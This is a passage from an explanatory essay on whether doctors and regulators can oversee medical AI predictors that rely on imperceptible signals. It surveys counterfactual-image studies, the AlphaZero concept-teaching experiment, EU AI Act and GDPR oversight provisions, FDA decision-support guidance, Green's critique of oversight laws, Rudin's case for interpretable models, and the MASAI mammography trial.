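Here *s* is the list of numbers for one image, *G* is the generator, *C* is the classifier's score and *eₖ* picks out the *k*th number. The step *d* depends on how much that number normally varies. The researchers kept the numbers that most often moved the score by more than 0.15. For each one, they animated the feature growing stronger and weaker, and showed the animations to a panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers.

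Some of the animations showed signs that doctors already knew. In the cataract model, changing one number added the pale spokes of a common type of cataract, and in the X-ray model, changing another enlarged the heart. This suggests that the method can find what a classifier uses.

One of the discovered signals was clearly a shortcut. A model that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave higher scores when the generator thickened the patient's eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Anyone can see eyeliner, but a doctor would have no reason to look for it when checking a blood result.

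### Where the panel's explanations ran out

Other results were harder to interpret. In retinal photographs, more visible vessels in the choroid (a layer behind the retina) raised the sex model's score for "male", the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The panel suspected a quirk of the dataset, perhaps that short-sightedness or pigmentation was unevenly distributed between men and women. This cue isn't among Delavari's five, so the two teams identified different cues for the same trait.

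The X-ray results are relevant to the dispute about whether the race signal comes from the patient or the image. A model trained to recognise Black patients responded to how clearly the bones stood out, the volume of the upper lungs and the height of the collarbones. The clarity of the bones could reflect the patient's body, though the panel would not rule out environmental causes or artefacts. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, so their height probably reflects how the technician took the image.

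But high collarbones lowered the score, when the panel had expected them to raise it. The panel had reasoned that Black patients would have more bedside films because they are more often in hospital. It then noted that White patients made up a larger share of the bedside films than of the standing ones in this dataset, which would explain the reversal. That explanation may well be right, but experts can find a plausible story for either direction, so their interpretation needs a separate test.

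Even the paper's own account of one finding is inconsistent. The results section links a score for "abnormal" with darker, over-exposed X-rays, but the abstract and discussion attribute the score to under-exposure. The panel suggested that bedside films vary more in exposure and come from sicker patients, which would fit both versions.

In some cases, the experts could see the change in the animation but couldn't describe it or say what it meant. This limits teaching, because a teacher who can't describe a cue can only show examples of it. Lang and colleagues also say that their method doesn't establish causes and may not reliably explain a model's output for an individual patient.

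### What dermatologists saw in altered skin images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used altered images to examine five models that detect melanoma, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generator made one version that the model classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing how the model had classified each version. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences.

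For every model, the difference they noted most often was darker pigmentation of the mole. It usually pushed the score towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's judgement. The exception was a model tested on magnified images, which it had not been trained on. Some models also used irregular networks of pigment, another sign that dermatologists look for. But the models also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which may have nothing to do with cancer.

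The design has advantages over a panel discussion because the dermatologists worked separately, so neither could persuade the other of an interpretation, and they saw enough images to show a general tendency. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), presents the approach as a general framework for auditing models. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at one of the participating universities, describes it as a chance for developers to correct problems.

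This method works less well for imperceptible signals. A difference appears on the list only if a dermatologist notices it, so the list depends on what people can see as well as on what the model uses. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle change could have a large effect on the prediction and still rank low. The generator may exaggerate a faint signal until people can see it, but it isn't guaranteed to.

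Newer generators make more convincing pictures. Experts in the 2025 study *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* found altered images of the retina realistic. The alterations included adding and removing lesions of known diseases. Finding out whether such pictures can teach doctors a sign they don't already know would take a test like Delavari's, on ordinary photographs.

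### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Outside medicine, the most ambitious attempt to teach experts what a model has learned comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its network that human players don't use, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

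They defined a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for the simplest direction that satisfied

*v · z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v · z⁻ₜ* at every move *t*

where *z⁺ₜ* and *z⁻ₜ* are the internal numbers along the better and the worse line. Such a direction stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

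The team tested each direction on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept it only if the weaker version didn't already know the concept and if practice on positions that illustrated the concept helped it solve new ones. These two requirements removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those directions fitted human games just as well as AlphaZero's own.

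The grandmasters were never told what the surviving concepts were. They first solved puzzles based on those concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move instead, and solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of four afterwards.

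The study was tiny and had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues accept that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, adds that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test and then rejected it, so they may have learned more than their scores show.

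In this experiment, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That standard is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is stronger than any grandmaster and its preferred line can be played out on the board. It would be a poor standard for training someone to review a model's decisions. A dermatologist who learned to judge moles by the texture of the surrounding skin would agree with the models more often, but she would also share their mistakes and be less able to catch them.

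### A real cue that the model may not use

Delavari's team checked their cues against measurements of eyes but didn't check whether the network uses them. The measurements show that men's retinas have slightly more vessel branches, and the training shows that people can learn to tell the sexes apart. Both findings could be true even if the network ignores branches and uses something else that varies with them, such as vessel thickness.

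Generated counterfactuals have the opposite weakness. Each image is altered to change the model's output, so something in the alteration affects the output, but the alteration may not match any difference between real patients. Ilyas and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice can fool a classifier, and a generator built to change the score could also add some of these along with the eyeliner.

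The two approaches would work better together. A team could use counterfactuals to find a cue, measure it in new patients to see whether it is real, and then alter it by some other means to test whether the score changes. For eyeliner, the last step only requires photographing the same people with and without make-up. For vessel branches, someone would have to edit the photographs, and the editing might leave traces that affect the score.

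Researchers can also make the change inside the network. In the preprint, Schut's team pushed AlphaZero's internal numbers towards a known chess theme, and it then solved more puzzles on that theme. They ran this test because a network can represent a concept without using it to choose a move.

### When a taught cue helps a reviewer

Teaching works best when one visible cue accounts for much of the model's error. A doctor who knows that a haemoglobin model responds to eyeliner can be wary of a high score when the patient is wearing it. She can use this information with her next patient, without learning new perceptual skills.

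Weak cues, even when they are real, are much less useful for checking single cases. Suppose a model that ranks 97 of 100 pairs of eyes correctly works alongside an ophthalmologist with Delavari's training, who gets 66% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would disagree with the model on about 35 pairs, and the model would be right on 33 of them. She has no good way to tell which two the model got wrong, and if she overruled it every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 97% to her own 66%.

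An expert who learns to see a cue also has to know what it means. She may see that an eye is probably a man's without knowing whether a heart-risk score relied on that, or whether it should have. Sex is a real risk factor for heart disease, so a model that uses it may be more accurate, whereas the colour balance of a photograph gives no information about a mole. To decide whether a cue is medically relevant, she needs medical evidence about many patients, which more practice with the images won't supply.

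## What do the laws on human oversight assume about the reviewer?

Laws on human oversight mostly assume that a reviewer with enough information, training and authority can tell when a predictor is wrong. When the predictor uses a signal she cannot perceive, she can still reject an output or stop the system, but she often has no basis for deciding in which cases to do so. American rules on medical software rely less on the reviewer, because software that analyses images stays regulated however well a doctor can check it.

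### Five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

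| What the overseer must be able to do | With an imperceptible signal |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected performance | Partly undermined. She can read about known limits, but can't spot a new fault from single cases |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Intact, but awareness doesn't tell her which outputs to doubt |
| Interpret the output correctly, with the tools available | Partly undermined. She can know what a score means, but not why this patient got it |
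| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | The power is intact, but she often lacks grounds for using it |
| Stop the system | Intact, if someone can tell her when to do it |

A radiologist can learn that about 80% of films with a score of 0.8 show pneumonia, even if she cannot perceive the signal the model uses. That is enough if "interpret" means only knowing how likely pneumonia is at a given score. But if it means knowing why a particular film scored 0.8, the tools that Article 14 mentions would often fail to explain the score, as the tests of saliency maps showed.

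Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. One such risk is a shortcut that the developers overlooked. But a radiologist with one film is unlikely to find a shortcut that the developers missed with thousands of labelled films.

It's unclear whether a predictor that uses an imperceptible signal could comply with Article 14. A developer might argue that a list of known limits and an override button are proportionate. A regulator might reply that people can't effectively oversee a system whose errors they can't detect. The wording leaves room for compliance, since it doesn't require the overseer to judge every case individually. Someone who audits the predictor every month and can switch it off is also overseeing it while it is in use.

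The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias has a different weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places this duty mainly on the provider (the company that supplies the system), and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives its radiologists two minutes per film may contribute more to automation bias than anything in the provider's manual. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that awareness is hard to enforce.

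### A second pair of eyes

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where applying the rule would be disproportionate.

Two reviewers help a great deal when both can judge the answer. If each confirms 90% of correct matches and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they let through 81% of the correct matches and only 4% of the wrong ones. If instead neither can tell a correct output from a wrong one, and each confirms 70% of both, together they let through 49% of both. The second reviewer has then only made the system slower and more likely to reject correct outputs.

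Adding a second reviewer may also make both reviewers less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

### When the duties begin

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. The original Act put medical devices in Annex I, so the later date probably applies to most diagnostic software.

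Regulators must also decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hospital has trained its radiologists and given them an override button. An experiment could test how many errors they catch on films that the predictor gets wrong. A hospital could easily pass the checklist but fail the experiment if its predictor relies on a signal that radiologists cannot perceive.

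### Article 22 and the diligent reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with several exceptions.

Baum and Laux explain the difference between the two laws by describing the reviewer as a gate or a switch. She is a gate if no decision can be issued without her, like a radiologist who must sign every report. She is a switch if the process would run without her but she can interrupt or change it. As worded, the test in Article 22 is whether a person took part in the decision, so a gate may be enough. Article 14 requires that the person be able to oversee effectively, so she must be a switch and able to intervene in practice.

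The law doesn't fit this account neatly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about human oversight, yet its rule that two people must confirm a biometric match means that nobody can act on the match without their approval. Baum and Laux do say that they aren't trying to interpret the Act's terms.

European data-protection authorities want human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the British regulator says that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22. Both warnings are about reviewers who don't try to assess the decision. A radiologist who reads the film carefully and considers the patient's history before agreeing with the model's score isn't rubber-stamping it, but she still hasn't checked the signal it is based on.

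The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in the *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit agency, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A loan officer's final approval may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22. Even so, in *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the vast majority of AI systems in use probably fall outside the rule because a person is involved somewhere. Their title compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since companies can use it to reassure people without saying what the human does.

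### The American test

American law treats a doctor's ability to check software as a reason to regulate it less. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

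1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from certain medical instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Software that analyses X-rays fails the first criterion, so it remains a medical device whatever explanations come with it, and the FDA can require clearance or approval before anyone sells it. In the FDA's examples, much depends on the type of input. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report can escape device requirements, but one that produces the findings from the image can't. A program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can also escape them.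 A model that made the same prediction from a retinal photograph, like the one Poplin's team built, would be a device.

This rule suits imperceptible signals in images quite well because it doesn't depend on what a radiologist can see. Regulating a model as a device doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a shortcut it has learned, but the doctor's review doesn't exempt the model from the regulator's.

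The fit is worse for text. Suppose a predictor estimates a patient's risk from nursing notes. The developer can describe the training data and test results in plain language, as the FDA recommends for the independent-review criterion. The predictor could still rely on faint clues to race, such as the word "husband". The FDA might object on other grounds, since it wants inputs to have accepted medical relevance and says doctors should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. But it accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a summary of the general approach, and a developer who doesn't know about the "husband" signal can't disclose it.

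The independent-review criterion also depends on what the developer intends, not on whether doctors can actually review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can do so.

The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasons and is more prone to automation bias when rushed. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical. A signal the doctor can't perceive limits her review just as a shortage of time does, except that giving her longer doesn't help.

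### Green's survey of 41 policies

The best-known criticism of oversight laws is Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two kinds of disputed American risk-scoring tools, used in criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm gives a prediction, which is close to case review.

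Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the result. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. Green finds that they broadly expect the reviewer to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to weigh all other relevant information without relying on the algorithm.

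He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on reviewers, which later experiments have added to, but some comes from courts and police forces. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but mainly to detain people whose scores favored release, and they have tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score.

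This evidence is strong overall but not uniform. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may be weighing public safety differently rather than simply making mistakes, although that wouldn't explain the racial gap. Green's evidence isn't specifically about imperceptible signals, but the conclusion should hold more firmly for them, since a judge can at least read the defendant's file and find a reason to disagree with the score.

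### False comfort and blame

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, but it allowed the tool because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is pointless if it changes none. In Green's view, if the court didn't trust the tool, it should have kept it out of the courtroom until it was better.

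Oversight rules can also shift blame to the people who work most directly with the system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to use the system.

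The officers deserve some of the blame because the Detroit match was clearly wrong. A radiologist who approves a wrong score that came from an imperceptible shortcut could not have noticed the error. If the law treats her signature as the safeguard, she may have to answer for an error that only the developer or the hospital could have found.

### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green proposes institutional oversight, rather than banning algorithms or leaving them to run alone. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve.

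The agency would begin by asking whether the use is acceptable at all. Green puts police facial recognition beyond a "red line", where better accuracy or better reviewers wouldn't help. For other uses, the role of the algorithm depends on how far tests have shown it to be accurate and fair, and on how much the decision calls for individual judgement:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
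|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

This scheme allows more automation than Green's criticism might lead readers to expect. Deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia is close to a pure prediction problem, so a thoroughly tested predictor could do most of it, and Green accepts that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. But people should stay in charge of decisions that need discretion, such as whether to put a frail patient on a ventilator, however good the predictor is.

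If the plan involves human reviewers, the agency must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, followed by continued monitoring after adoption, such as checking overrides for racial disparities. Without such evidence, the agency should assume that oversight doesn't work. As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's consent for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as they already do for new regulations.

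For imperceptible signals, this has the advantage that a councillor only needs to understand test results, not see the signal herself. But the experiments could mislead her if they include only errors that reviewers can see. Radiologists who catch 80% of those errors may catch hardly any that come from the scanner's grain, and a test can't include errors that its designers don't know about.

Green's default of keeping decisions with people until there is evidence for an algorithm can also cause harm, because people make mistakes too. If a retinal photograph does reveal heart disease early, some patients will suffer while the hospital waits for proof. Green designed his process for governments, so a private hospital or bank would need some other body to give approval, though he thinks much of his analysis applies outside government.

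### Treating supervised systems as automated

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, largely shares Green's doubts but still puts its hopes in the person overseeing the system in real time. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls this the most consequential kind of oversight and describes assumptions that often make it fail.

One assumption is that a system will hand difficult cases to a person. The EDPS notes that a system may be unable to recognise the limits of its competence, and recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each output. These would help with a blurred X-ray but would help less when the model relies on a shortcut. A pneumonia predictor that identifies the hospital from the image may be very confident for the wrong reason, and its rationale may not mention the hospital.

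The laws also assume that the operator has real authority. When the British exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Operators with that power may still hesitate to use it because the system seems to have information they lack. When the system uses a signal they cannot perceive, they may be right, which makes the hesitation hard to overcome through training.

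The most useful idea in the EDPS paper is that an organisation should treat a system as if it were running on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. A hospital that did this couldn't count the radiologist's signature as evidence that the predictor is safe. It would need the same safeguards as for a predictor with no reviewer, with her reading of the film as an additional check.

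### Who needs to notice what

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, break monitoring into steps: having access to the right information, noticing the important parts, and interpreting them correctly. If the signal is imperceptible, an overseer who looks only at the film cannot complete the noticing step.

But a reviewer can also look beyond the film. Their examples of warning signs include an unusual spread of outputs and differences between the training data and the setting where the system is now used. Someone could notice that the share of positive scores doubled the week the hospital replaced its scanners, even if they couldn't see what the new scanners changed. A safety officer monitoring a dashboard is more likely to notice this than a radiologist with a patient waiting.

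They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, which is a better standard than whether someone was present. They haven't shown that their framework reduces harm. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it helped them find unclear responsibilities and hidden dependencies, but they didn't measure errors or injuries.

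Baum and Laux add that one person often has both roles. A radiologist who must sign each report is part of the process, but the hospital may also rely on her to supervise it. They warn that this reduces her distance from the system, and recommend an independent overseer at another level who looks at overall patterns. Working with a predictor for years can reduce that distance further, because she may come to judge risk the way the predictor does.

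### Why keep a human at all?

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person, although a hospital might save money by removing reviewers if they can't judge the signal and sometimes reduce accuracy.

Someone has to be answerable to the patient, and a predictor can't be, because it has no duty of care and no licence to lose. Green, despite his criticism, accepts that treating an individual fairly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context, and that people feel dehumanised when an algorithm evaluates them. A predictor may correctly detect a patient's pneumonia, but the standard treatment may still be wrong for him because he is dying of something else and wants to go home. His doctor can take responsibility for the treatment decision without knowing how the predictor reached its score.

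The radiologist can fairly answer for reading the film, considering the patient's history, keeping to the predictor's documented limits and reporting results that look odd. The developer and the hospital's managers should answer for which signals the predictor uses, because they have the data to find out. Gaube and colleagues raise the usual objection that responsibility without control is scapegoating. This is a good reason not to blame the radiologist for everything, but she can still have some responsibility.

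People also need someone who can change a decision when they challenge it. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after a fully automated decision. Green finds this protection weak because it relies on people who have already been harmed to know their rights and wait for a remedy, and the human reviewer may do no better than the machine. An imperceptible signal makes a challenge harder because nobody can point to the flaw. People can still dispute the result with new evidence, such as a CT scan or proof of income that the bank never had. This gives the reviewer much more to go on than an appeal that only sends the same film to another radiologist.

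Of the reviewer's powers, the power to stop the system depends least on being able to perceive the signals it uses. The reviewer needs authority and a reason to act, and the reason can come from someone else's figures. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a clinical lead suspends the software for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor, and she can do both without perceiving the signals herself.

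## What can oversight rest on when the reviewer cannot judge the signal?

When a reviewer can't judge the signal, oversight can rest on models that people can read, trials that measure what happens to patients, audits that compare groups and hospitals, or experiments that change the input. Trials and audits are the most useful here because they can expose a failure even when no one knows its cause. But they need many ill patients, and their results may not apply to another hospital or to the next version of the software.

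### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain ones they can't follow. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to see how it reaches an answer. They can read the rule that produces the score rather than rely on a separate explanation that may be wrong.

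A simple model might be less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that this is always so. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, for someone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, for anyone with more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
4. For everyone else, predict no arrest.

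On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors. A computer found the list by searching for the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

If λ is 0.01, for example, the computer adds a rule only when the rule corrects at least 1% of cases.

Rudin gives a technical reason to expect interpretable models that predict well in many fields. When data are limited, many different models usually predict almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and she has some evidence for it. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models predicted just as well. In her work predicting failures in New York's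 electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

### Does this work for images?

Rudin's best examples use facts that mean something on their own, such as age or debt, but a short list of rules about pixels would be useless because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, she proposes a network that picks out typical patches from its training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay. It then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble those patches and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

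Such a network might support a pneumonia score on an X-ray by showing a patch of the patient's lung beside a similar patch from an earlier patient. The radiologist sees haze in both and accepts the explanation. But the network calculates similarity from its internal numbers, and it may have matched the patches by the grain that the detector left in the images. If so, she has seen the real steps of the calculation and still misunderstood them, as she might with a heat map.

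Rudin writes that if Zech's team had used an interpretable model, the word "portable" on their X-rays would never have gone unnoticed. That is believable for a printed word, which anyone would recognise in a patch of the image, but much less believable for a faint difference in brightness.

A developer could keep imperceptible signals out by building an interpretable model from findings that radiologists mark by hand. This would also exclude useful signals, such as whatever the retinal model used to predict heart disease. Rudin argues that if a pattern is strong enough to help a black box, an interpretable model might find it too. That may be true, but nobody can judge a sum of 700 faint differences, even when they can see every weight.

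An interpretable rule can also contain a stand-in for an attribute it leaves out. The list for predicting arrests doesn't mention race, but Rudin says age and criminal history were correlated with race in all her datasets. A judge can see that the rule uses age, but she needs outcomes for each group to see how the rule affects that group.

Rudin suggests banning black-box models from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This seems easy to justify, because a hospital or bank would then know how much accuracy it gained by accepting a model that nobody can read. The rule would probably change practice more in lending than in radiology.

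### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The case for judging a model by its results starts from ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. Treatments with convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were more likely to get lung cancer and to die than those who weren't.

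If careful testing is a better guide than theory, a hospital should prefer a well-tested model that nobody understands to a less accurate one that everybody understands. However, doctors may use an interpretable model more sensibly, so that patients do better with it even though the model alone is less accurate. That is a good reason to measure patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position, computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow the process. They argue that explanations don't remove the need for trust, because if one algorithm explains another, the doctor has to trust the explaining algorithm, which she can't follow either. This is a good argument against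 explanation methods but a weak one against Rudin's simplest models, which don't need a second algorithm to explain them.

Durán and Jongsma accept that an algorithm's reliability isn't enough to justify acting on its results. A doctor may have good reason to believe a diagnosis and still have to work out what is best for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments convincing but think there are still reasons for fear, including this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

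A further difficulty with imperceptible signals is that a process is reliable only for some set of cases. A predictor may be correct for 95% of a hospital's patients but only 70% of one group among them, or become less accurate when the hospital buys a new scanner. The comparison with aspirin fails here because aspirin acts in the patient's body, and bodies are fairly similar from one hospital to the next. A predictor's unknown mechanism may depend on the scanner, which can differ much more between hospitals.

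### What the MASAI trial measured

MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, is the largest completed trial of AI in cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software first scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

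The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for deaths, which take much longer to study. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

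| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Its preset limit was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate with software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the software passed narrowly. ecancer's article says that the software reduced these cancers by 12%, but the trial doesn't establish a reduction, since the interval also includes an 18% increase.

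The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. Women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. With software, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have appeared only after the two years, or never caused harm.

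This is still strong evidence, and collecting it did not require knowing which signals the software used. The results include the errors radiologists made by trusting the software too much or by ignoring it. They also include cancers that everyone missed at screening but that appeared within two years.

### Other ways of using the software

A trial tests a way of working as much as it tests a model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, sets MASAI beside two other studies:

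| Study | How radiologists used the software | Cancers found, compared with usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | To choose one or two readers and mark suspicious areas | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | In place of one of two radiologists | 4% more (95% interval from no change to 9% more) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Alone | 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more) |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | To support a single radiologist | 13.8% more |

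The review calculates an average over the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. In MASAI, using the software also cut the work of reading mammograms by 44.2%, which matters where radiologists are scarce. But MASAI had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists' review contributed. ScreenTrustCAD did test the software alone and found that it was not meaningfully worse at detecting cancer than the usual two readers.

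### A new hospital, a new version or a small group

MASAI took place at four sites in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one software product and mostly experienced radiologists. If the software relied partly on something specific to that machine, the trial's results would still have been good, so a hospital with a different machine can't tell from them whether its own patients would benefit.

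Even the same hospital may soon be using a different version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). The newer version is probably better, but MASAI didn't test it. Because the top score decided which women got a second reader in the trial, the newer version would send a different set of women to two radiologists.

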